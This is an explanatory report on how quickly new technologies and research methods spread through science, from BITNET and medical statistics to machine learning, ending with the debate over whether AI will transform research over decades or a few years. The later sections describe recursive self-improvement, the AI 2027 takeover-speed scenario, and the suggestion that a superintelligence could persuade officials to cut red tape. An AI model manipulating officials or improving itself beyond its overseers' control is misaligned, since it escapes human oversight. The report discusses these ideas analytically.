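The date a university connected to a network is weak evidence of whether individual researchers used it. A biologist on a connected campus might have gone years without opening an email account, and a computer scientist on an unconnected campus might already have been using a different network. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes researchers use the latest technology available to them.

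If a network connection affects only the people who use it, the average effect on a campus equals the share of researchers who use the network multiplied by their average gain. A 3.5% average gain could mean that everyone used BITNET and gained 3.5%, or that a fifth used it and gained 17.5%. The connection records do not show which of these happened.

There is little direct evidence of how much researchers used networks. Winkler and colleagues date the general take-off of email to around 1994 or 1995, when BITNET was already in decline, and say cheaper personal computers and the web helped. They also describe a study of economists and political scientists that judged access by whether National Bureau of Economic Research working papers listed an email address. None did before January 1997, and almost all did from January 1999. But the bureau began to require addresses after January 1997,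 so the increase probably had more to do with that rule than with authors' habits.

Surveys that asked researchers about their own network use have a different weakness, which is that they don't separate cause from effect. In a 1993 survey that Ding and colleagues review, oceanographers who used computer networks more also published more. The networks may have helped them publish, or productive scientists with many collaborators may have had more reason to use the networks.

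### How long the effects took

Agrawal and Goldfarb counted each university as connected from the year after its actual link, partly to allow for publication delays. Collaboration began to rise one year after this counted date and was substantially higher after two or three years, which is three to four years after the actual link. Half of the 270 universities had joined by about the end of 1985, so the increase at a typical university would have come around 1989, eight years after BITNET began. Patenting rose sooner, starting in the year after the connection and growing over the next three years.

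These delays are short compared with those for electricity, probably because researchers could use email without changing much else about how their laboratories worked. But they cover only the time before changes in who wrote papers together and how many patents universities filed. The BITNET studies do not identify a year when total research output clearly began to rise.

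## How long do new research methods take to spread from field to field?

Adopting a new research method takes more work than adopting email, because researchers have to learn the method, decide whether it suits their question and convince reviewers that the results are sound. Successful statistical methods have taken about five years to gain a foothold in medicine, and most new ones take longer or never gain one. Machine learning took roughly three decades to go from 1% to 10% of studies in the physical sciences and engineering, and most other fields are still well below 10%.

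### Statistical methods in medicine

In 1994 Douglas Altman and Steven Goodman measured how long new statistical techniques took to reach medical journals by timing how long the paper that introduced each technique took to collect 25 citations. This usually took four to six years, according to *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011). An article explaining an existing technique could collect 500 citations in the same time. Medical researchers therefore probably learned many techniques from such articles, and citations of the original papers understate how many people used them.

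Some important methods spread much more slowly at first. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published their way of estimating survival rates in 1958, and it later became standard in medicine. By Altman and Goodman's count, medical journals cited the paper only six times in its first ten years.

The range of four to six years also describes only techniques that reached 25 citations, and most do not get that far quickly. In *Dissemination of novel biostatistics methods*, Wahlquist, Muhammad and colleagues (2018) identified 428 articles that introduced a new method in a sample from statistics journals published in 2010. By April 2017, about seven years later, half had eight citations or fewer, three quarters had 15 or fewer, and 19 had none. These counts include citations by other statisticians, so even fewer of the methods had reached medical researchers.

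A method can go almost unused even when many studies need it. Patients often see a doctor more when they are ill, so their medical records exaggerate how ill they usually are. Statisticians developed a correction for this problem, called inverse-intensity weighting, in the early 2000s. The problem is common in studies based on medical records but, according to Wahlquist and colleagues, researchers had used the correction as their main analysis only once before 2016.

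Ready-made computer code may help new methods spread. Among articles that anyone could read on the journal's website, those that came with code had about twice as many citations as those without. Among articles behind a paywall, code made no detectable difference. Authors who share code may differ in other ways, such as how well they describe their methods, so the code may not explain the whole difference.

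How quickly a method spreads also depends on how much of a study it changes. A statistician can run a new analysis on existing data, but a new trial design changes how doctors enrol and treat patients, so everyone has to agree to it before the trial begins. The continual reassessment method, a trial design published in 1990, recalculates the best dose of a cancer drug as each patient's results come in. Three decades later, most early-stage cancer trials still used an older rule that doctors could apply without a statistician. Similarly, most factory owners had started with the kind of electric drive that required the least rebuilding.

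There is no single typical lag for research methods. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of delays in health research and found that few measured the same thing. Three estimated a delay of 17 years, which people now often quote as the time research takes to reach medical practice, but each timed a different part of the process.

### Waiting for a new generation

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win mainly because their opponents eventually die. If he was right, how fast methods spread would depend on how long academics' careers last. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by comparing the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with similar specialities whose leading scientist was still alive.

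After a dominant scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the speciality, while other researchers published about 8% more. These newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that the newcomers had been reluctant to compete with the dominant scientist, and that some of their work was valuable.

However, an 8% increase is modest and implies that most outside research went ahead while the eminent scientist was alive. The study also measured who published in a speciality, not which methods they used. A method can spread without anyone retiring if established researchers learn it or work with someone who knows it. Machine learning has recently spread across almost every field in about ten years, much less than the length of an academic career.

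### Machine learning since 1960

Machine learning counts as a research method here when researchers use it to collect or analyse a study's data, not when they ask a language model for help with writing or coding. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) provides the longest record of this use. It classifies 227 million articles, books, dissertations and preprints from 1960 to 2024, using abstracts from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work.

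A language model checked each abstract for AI methods in two steps. It first copied out the sentences that described the study's methods. Then, given only those sentences, it listed the methods and marked whether any involved AI. The first step was meant to exclude works that merely discuss AI, such as an essay on the ethics of medical algorithms.

To check the results, five people read 911 abstracts, with three judging each one. They resolved the differences among their own labels, then the differences between their labels and the model's. Measured against the final labels, 85.8% of the works the model classified as using AI did use it (precision), and the model found 97.9% of the works that used AI (recall). For every 100 works that used AI, it therefore missed about two and wrongly included about 16 others. Castro-Torres and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 6.7% and a false-positive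 rate of 0.88%, but they appear to have swapped the two, because the precision and recall imply many more false positives than false negatives.

The measured recall is probably higher than the recall across the full collection. The sample contained about equal numbers of works that the model had classified as using AI, using other methods and reporting no method. In the full collection, works classified as using AI are a small minority, so even a low rate of missed AI use among the rest adds up to many works. Part of the error also comes from disagreement about what counts as AI. The human readers agreed with each other in only 75.4% of cases and found some techniques on the border between AI and ordinary statistics hard to classify.

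AI use began to grow steadily in the physical sciences and engineering in the late 1980s, about three decades after computer scientists founded the field of AI. Among works in this domain that reported a method, about 1% used AI in the 1990s. Growth sped up sharply in this domain around 2015 and in the other domains a year or so later. The table shows how widely each domain had adopted AI by 2024, along with its leading field.

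| Domain | Share using AI, 2024 | Leading field, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business, management and accounting, 5.7% |

These are shares of works that report a method. Only about half of all works in each domain reported one in 2024, so the shares of all published work are about half as large. Fields also vary widely around these averages. In education, and in the arts and humanities, fewer than 1% of works that report a method used AI.

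The growth was still broad. Between 2005 and 2024 the share at least quadrupled in every field except control and systems engineering, which had been among the first to adopt AI and where it nearly tripled. The share rose twentyfold in medicine and twelvefold in the arts and humanities, though from very low levels. Castro-Torres and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, but how high the shares will go is hard to predict from the early phase of an S-curve.

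The era of AI in the physical sciences is already about thirty years old by Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1% starting point, but the technology changed during that time. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) traced AI terms through about 1.1 million papers from 1970 to 2017. Expert systems, which follow rules written by people, became prominent around 1990. Neural networks and data mining grew soon afterwards, and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew extremely fast in the last years of the data. Most of the growth in AI use after 2015 therefore came soon after a large improvement in the methods, which cheaper computing and free software had made easier to use. The thirty-year lag applies to AI as a whole, and the lag for deep learning was much shorter.

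AI also spread between countries in a different order from BITNET, which leading American universities joined first. Rich countries publish the most AI-based research per person, but AI's share of research is highest in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria. Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that these countries are concentrating their resources on AI. Another possible reason is that some of them publish relatively more in engineering and less in the humanities.

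### What abstracts leave out

An abstract covers only the main points of a study, so authors often leave out methods that played a supporting role. Castro-Torres and colleagues measured the effect of these omissions by applying a similar procedure to the full texts of 347,522 articles in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that publishes research from all fields. They identified AI methods in 7.6% of the full texts but only 2.1% of the abstracts.

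| Domain | *PLOS ONE* abstracts | *PLOS ONE* full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Health sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% |

The social sciences and humanities have the lowest share in the main results but the second highest in the *PLOS ONE* full texts. This is partly because *PLOS ONE* publishes mostly quantitative research, so its social science is not typical. The full-text figures may also be too high, since nobody checked them against human readers' judgments. The true shares across all research are probably between the two sets of figures.

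The check also shows that AI use grew quickly in recent years, but not as quickly as mentions of it in abstracts. The share of *PLOS ONE* abstracts that reported AI methods rose about fourfold, from 1.1% in the years up to 2019 to 4.6% in 2020–2024. The share of full texts that did so only slightly more than doubled, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Some of the rise in abstracts therefore probably came from authors becoming more likely to name their AI methods there, perhaps because AI had become fashionable or because they had settled on standard ways to describe it.

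A search for AI terms gives a different result again, because it also counts works that discuss or develop AI without using it to answer a research question. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (*Oil & Water?*, 2024) found that nearly 9% of all papers in 2022 had an AI term in the abstract, up roughly thirteenfold since 1985, but they note that they can't tell how many of these papers used AI. When Castro-Torres and colleagues compared such a search with their own classification, mentions consistently exceeded use in the physical sciences and engineering, where many researchers build AI systems, and in the social sciences and humanities, where many write about AI's effects. Mentions and use were about equal until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in the health sciences.

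### Topics and retractions

AI has reached nearly every field, but within most fields researchers use it for a narrow range of topics. Castro-Torres and colleagues calculated what share of works belonged to the five most common topics. In most fields this share was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI than among other works. One plausible reason is that researchers start where suitable data already exist, such as large collections of medical images.

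AI has also not replaced older ways of analysing data. Between a third and a half of the works that used AI also reported a linear model, such as ordinary regression, compared with about a quarter of works that used only other methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI depends on existing approaches and has changed research less than its growth implies. But researchers often run a simple regression to see whether a machine-learning model does better, which would produce the same pattern.

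Adjusted for publication type, year and language, works that used AI had higher retraction rates than other works in every field of the social sciences and humanities and in nearly every field of the health sciences. The difference was largest in education, at about 12 per 1,000 works. In dentistry, where the difference was among the smallest, the rate was 0.92 per 1,000 for works that used AI and 0.44 per 1,000 for works that used other methods. In the physical sciences and engineering, works that used AI had the highest retraction rate in only four of 17 fields.

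This pattern would make sense if researchers who build AI methods make fewer mistakes with them than researchers who borrow them, but Castro-Torres and colleagues did not examine why journals retracted the works. Fraudulent papers may use AI terms because the subject is fashionable, and a publisher that withdraws many such papers at once can greatly raise the retraction rate in a small field. Works that use AI also attract more citations, and so perhaps more scrutiny, but the difference remained among works with at least one citation.

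### Part of the field or a separate group?

A method can spread to every field and still belong to a small group of specialists in each one. To find out whether this has happened with AI, Duede and colleagues measured how evenly papers that mention AI are spread across each field's journals. They ranked a field's n journals from the lowest share of such papers, x₁, to the highest, xₙ, and calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

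G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

They call 1 − G the "ubiquity" of AI in the field. Suppose a field has four journals, and the shares of their papers that mention AI are 2%, 2%, 4% and 8%. Then G is 0.31 and ubiquity is 0.69. If only one of the four published any AI papers, ubiquity would be 0.25. Across 20 fields from 1985 to 2022, average ubiquity was 0.15, so AI papers were heavily concentrated in a few journals. But in the last decade of the data, ubiquity rose quickly in every field.

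Duede and colleagues then tested whether AI papers resembled the other papers in their field. They used software that represents each title and abstract as a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. In 16 of the 20 fields, the average AI paper had become less like the average non-AI paper since 1985. Similarity fell most in environmental science, by 13%. In a statistical model, AI also tended to be more widely spread across a field's journals in years when the field's AI papers were less like the rest. Duede and colleagues compare this to oil and water, since AI work spreads over a field without mixing into it.

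The comparison is probably too strong. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a field's AI papers and its other papers was 0.94. The statistical model adjusts for permanent differences between fields but not for trends that all fields share, so the link may only reflect two things that changed over the same decades. Duede and colleagues also identified AI papers by the AI terms in them, so those papers are bound to differ somewhat from the rest.

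*Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence of separation because it also examines who works with whom. It analyses about 856,000 papers published in neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019. Overall, 3% had an AI term in the title or abstract, but the share had reached about 10% by 2019. Nearly all the journals published some AI papers, but a few published a large share of them. AI papers cited computer science, physics and statistics much more than other neuroscience papers did.

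The researchers were divided in a similar way. Among 886,000 authors with at least three papers, about 21% had at least one AI paper, but only 0.6% had AI papers as half or more of their work. Many of the authors with the most AI papers had trained in fields such as computer science or engineering and then moved into neuroscience, while those with a neuroscience background typically had only a few. Researchers who published AI papers also became more isolated from other neuroscientists in the network of coauthors. But Fontaine and colleagues also found that the disciplines AI papers cited became steadily more like those that other neuroscience papers cited.

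Gargiulo and colleagues measured how far AI papers were from computer science, mathematics and statistics, based on how often papers cite different disciplines together. AI research drew on a wide range of disciplines before 1988, including psychology and philosophy, then became concentrated around those three until 2010, and has since spread out again. They also found that researchers who mainly develop AI rarely wrote papers with those who mainly apply it, and that a small group who worked with both carried most of the knowledge between the two groups. If new methods still depend on such people, a shortage of them could slow adoption, much as a shortage of experienced engineers slowed the electrification of factories.

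These three studies probably exaggerate the separation, because each identified AI papers by the terms in their titles or abstracts. Once a method becomes routine, researchers have less reason to mention it there. Of the 26,000 *PLOS ONE* articles with AI methods in the full text, at least 19,000 had none that the model could identify in the abstract. AI may have been one of several ordinary tools in many of these articles, as one would expect if it had become part of the field.

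## What does the "AI as normal technology" view claim, and why does it expect decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that even if AI models keep improving quickly, AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, much as machine learning took decades to spread through the sciences. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. That September, they answered common misreadings of it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

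### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. A normal technology can also be unpredictable. The guide points out that the rise of AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had thought imminent had not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, that will decide its own future.

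Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI is normal technology" to make three claims. They describe today's AI as a tool, and they predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and that its largest effects will take decades. They also argue that people should treat it as a tool and stay in control of it. They offer the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

The guide separates its economic argument, which is based on barriers to diffusion, from its safety argument, which is based on people's ability to control AI systems. A reader can accept one and reject the other. Only the economic argument is relevant to how fast AI spreads through universities.

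### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The essay distinguishes the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. The guide divides adoption into what individuals have to learn and how organisations and laws have to change, which makes four stages. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example from software for each stage. The table sets these examples beside a hypothetical case from sociology.

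| Stage | Example from the slides | Example from sociology | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models | A model can analyse survey data | Developers have to find new methods |
| Products | An AI code editor | A tool analyses confidential surveys and records every step | A capable model is not yet a useful product |
| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps | A sociologist learns what the tool does well | People change their habits slowly |
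| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Journals and funders change their rules | Many people have to agree |

A high score on a test of data analysis does not make a model useful to the sociologist. Her surveys may use codes that only the original team understands, and her university may forbid her to send the data to an outside company. Prospect magazine's summary of the essay mentions two products that had similar problems outside the laboratory: a system that failed to predict sepsis in hospitals, and self-driving cars, which have to handle rare situations on the road.

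People can be slow to adopt a product even after it is released. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT in 2024. Almost a year later, according to the guide, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5, released in August 2025, began to choose the type of model automatically. Better product design can therefore remove some of the learning that slows early adoption.

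Adaptation is slower and much less certain, because no single user can bring it about. Suppose the sociologist can now run 500 versions of an analysis in an afternoon. Her journal still has to decide whether she must report all 500, and her funder has to decide whether to pay for computing instead of research assistants. Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as an example of an institution that has failed to adapt. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the harm from the delay. The factory owners David describes had a similar problem, because buying a motor was much easier than rebuilding the mill around it.

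According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor class most advances in generative AI as invention and a few as product development, and they see wide diffusion as still distant.

### The argument in steps

Narayanan and Kapoor don't number their premises, but the economic argument comes to roughly this:

1. AI changes the economy and society when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
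2. Before a new capability has large effects, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to change.
3. Most of the barriers at these later stages lie outside the AI system, so a better model does not remove them.
4. For earlier general-purpose technologies, these stages took decades.
5. AI's transformative effects will therefore also take decades, however fast its capabilities improve.

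Because of premise 3, the conclusion doesn't depend on how capable models become. Suppose the four stages happen one after another, and a change in research needs one year for the capability, two for the product, four for researchers to learn it, and fifteen for journals, funders and universities to adapt. The total is 22 years. If developers produced the capability tomorrow, the change would still take 21 years. But if better models also halved the time needed for the other three stages, it would take ten and a half.

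The first two premises are hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the thesis strikes many readers as almost a tautology. Premise 4 is sound as history, although email reached universities much faster than electricity reached factories. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3. The guide's argument for it is that in workplaces already full of technology and regulation, earlier software has sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so something else usually limits the overall speed.

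Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a barrier that slowed the spread of the internet is gone. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers to become affordable and then for connections to improve, while a new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels dramatically faster because people have to decide whether to adopt each new use as soon as they hear of it.

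### Why a breakthrough should not change one's view

Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5's release, apparently because some readers found the model disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor called this reaction strange. They had predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities improved rapidly, so they wrote that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough announced the next day would be evidence for or against their view.

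This is consistent for someone who already accepts premise 3, but it is too strong for an undecided reader. Suppose she gives equal odds to the normal technology view and to a rival view on which powerful AI transforms the world within a few years. The rival view needs breakthroughs, so she puts the chance of one this year at 80% if that view is right. She puts it at 40% if the normal technology view is right, because capabilities might then advance or stall. If a breakthrough comes, Bayes' rule raises her probability for the rival view from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The breakthrough isn't evidence about how fast institutions adapt, but it removes one way the rival view could have failed.

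She would have no reason to move if she had expected equally fast progress under both views. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for rapid progress but do not commit to it.

### Reliability as a brake

AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, yet leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this unevenness with 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that have, for example, different names or a different layout. The Google team asked each of 18 models every question six times, without web search or other tools.

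Most tests report how often a single answer is right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right every time. If it answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers in a family are correct.

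| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Each of the 18 models could solve nearly every question family at least once, so most failures were lapses on tasks the model could do. The failures were also hard to predict, because among the 12 best models, failing one question was only a weak sign that the model would fail its close variants. A researcher who tries a tool on a few cases therefore learns less than she might expect about how it will do on the next one.

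About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and text in images was among the hardest categories for models. That is bad news for a historian with a shelf of parish registers. Suppose transcribing a page by hand takes ten minutes and checking a model's transcription takes six. If she checks every page and redoes the wrong ones by hand, the average time per page is

6 + 10 × (1 − p)

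minutes, where p is the share of pages the model gets right. At 90% accuracy this is 7 minutes, and at 98% it is 6.2. The extra accuracy saves her less than a minute because she still checks everything. Once the model is dependable enough for her to check only one page in ten, the average drops below one minute. Unreliable AI can thus hold back the gains from a tool for a long time and then stop doing so rather suddenly.

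These scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday research, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail while they were writing the test. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly. Someone who made random mistakes at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people tend to repeat their answers, so they would score higher, but nobody tested their consistency, and their score may not exceed that of the best models.

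Reliability also gives only weak support to the argument that adoption will take decades. Unreliable models slow adoption today, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but reliability is a property of the model, so developers can improve it without waiting for a journal or a funder. GPT-6 Astra got all 16 answers right in 83.4% of cases, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 92.4%, which cut the shortfall by more than half. Progress on longer tasks may be slower. Kapoor and Narayanan helped to write a 2026 paper on the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. According to Kelly and colleagues, the paper found that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. Unless that changes, poor reliability could keep slowing adoption for some years, though probably not for decades.

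### What would count against the view?

Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions. They wrote that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. When the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, asked what the world would look like in 2027, the answer was "pretty much like the world in 2025".

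The first two predictions are about the limits of AI's abilities, not how fast it spreads. An AI system that beat every human forecaster would refute them, but governments might still take twenty years to rely on it. The prediction about 2027 is more relevant to how fast AI spreads, but it is vague because people can disagree about how different the world has to look.

Slow change in the next few years would not confirm the view either. On a logistic curve, a technology that will take thirty years to spread and one that will take ten can both look minor at first. Someone who expects a sudden transformation in 2029 also expects fairly ordinary years before it. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

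Evidence about the later stages would be more telling. If universities, journals and funders reorganised around AI within three or four years, and reliable knowledge then grew measurably faster in many fields, that would be strong evidence against premise 3. An AI-assisted proof of a major conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis, would be a small example of how this might begin. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so the result could add to mathematics without any change in how mathematicians work. But few fields have such a check, and a single proof would not show that knowledge was growing faster.

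The view is harder to refute because it is also a prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If AI did transform society in five years, they could say that people had chosen badly and keep their causal account. But they do not rely on this argument. In the guide, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. They write that crossing such thresholds would put their claims about non-technical barriers under much more strain.

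### Self-improvement, and the position in 2026

The most important exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this would not produce superintelligence, because improving a system's technical design cannot remove the bottlenecks outside it. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

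The two statements are in tension, because if the outside limits hold however capable AI becomes, self-improvement should make no difference to the thesis. The footnote makes sense only if the authors are not certain of premise 3 and suspect that sufficiently capable AI might get around barriers that have held back every earlier technology.

In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan began by arguing that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement, an exception that had previously been in the footnotes. In 2025 he and Kapoor had thought AI researchers were nowhere near self-improvement. Now he said that AI's capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly and that people should take self-improvement seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly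 put everyone out of work.

The rest of the position has changed little. In February 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a post that applied the framework to law and argued that AI would not automatically make legal services cheaper. Narayanan was still making the general case in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). He and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book, which they had planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

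How much the exception matters depends on how likely it is. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records the odds two forecasters gave to an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put them above 50%. Ege Erdil put them at around 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. These are two people's judgements, and an AI that outperforms every expert could still run into the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But even at Erdil's odds, there is about a one in five chance that the condition attached to the forecast of decades will fail within a little over two years.

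## Why do others expect AI to spread much faster?

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread depends on their claim that better models do not remove the barriers outside the models. People who expect faster change dispute this claim. Some think a few AI companies can transform research without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Others think sufficiently capable AI will speed up laboratory science, or will be as easy to take on as a new colleague.

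### AI that does AI research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. By mid-2027 in its scenario, AI agents do most of the research at a fictional AI company and make the company's progress ten times as fast.

An example with invented numbers shows why faster AI research could matter. Suppose the first generation of models takes a year to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research on the next. The second generation takes six months, the third takes three, and ten generations take just under two years instead of ten. If each generation needs at least three months of experiments, the total is three and a half years. But if each generation makes research only 10% faster, ten generations take almost seven years. The forecast therefore depends much more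 on how far each generation speeds up the next than on a modest minimum time for experiments.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects this kind of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, and he argues that the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor drew much of their evidence of slow adoption from systems that predict crime or sepsis. A hospital has to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

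In his account, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies know the tools better than anyone and face little regulation, so few of the usual barriers apply to them. He thinks that once they had superintelligence, it could help overcome the remaining barriers, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

If he is right, knowledge could grow faster even if academics hardly changed how they work, because AI companies could do much of the research themselves. But the boldest adopters have less control over the pace when they depend on cautious ones. For example, a laboratory that uses AI for everything still has to wait for approval from an ethics committee that uses it less.

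Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI needs slow feedback from the real world, as self-driving cars did for more than two decades. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI may one day learn from far less data than it needs now. This is a good reason to doubt a fixed limit, but it doesn't show when AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. At the central estimate, AI alone would have made progress at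 least 1.5 times as fast as before. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The study also covers only one company, in a field where researchers can run most experiments on computers. It supports the early steps of *AI 2027*, but a doubling is far less than a tenfold speedup, and the study provides little evidence about fields that work with cells or archives.

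### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses biology as his main example in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, starting only once "powerful AI" exists. By this he means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. It would design experiments and invent methods as well as analyse data.

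Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

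This would not automatically make biology ten times as fast. If major discoveries produce half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, the overall speedup is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

and a century of progress takes about 18 years. Amodei's forecast needs the rest of biology to speed up too. He expects this because he thinks most other advances follow from the major ones.

He concedes that intelligence has limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data are sometimes missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what researchers can do, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways past some of these obstacles over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with experiments on cells. But he is very sceptical that it could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to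 wait for the results of others.

If each discovery needs at least a year of experiments, ten years is enough for any number of independent discoveries, but not for eleven that each depend on the one before. So the forecast depends heavily on his belief that most major discoveries are independent. He supports this mainly with his own experience as a biologist.

Clinical trials add another delay. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he assumes that very effective drugs could take about a year. The vaccines are an optimistic guide for other drugs, because governments paid for them in advance and the many infections during the pandemic made them easier to test. A drug against ageing would take much longer unless researchers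 found a reliable early sign that it worked.

Amodei relies less on self-improvement than *AI 2027* does. In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he expects self-improvement to have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because other limits matter more once intelligence is plentiful. He accepts many of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe but expects them to cause delays of years rather than decades.

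### Taking on an agent instead of a tool

An AI agent that could do a whole job might use the job descriptions, supervisors and staff budgets that employers already have, and so need much less complementary investment than earlier tools did. A factory, for example, needed a new layout to get the most out of electric motors, but it could take on a new employee without rebuilding anything.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel suggested to Amodei that AI should spread quickly because it is easier to take on than a human employee. He said an agent can read a company's files in minutes and its copies can share knowledge. An employer who has tested one copy can also add another without worrying that it will be worse. Employers already pay over $50 trillion in wages despite the difficulty of hiring people.

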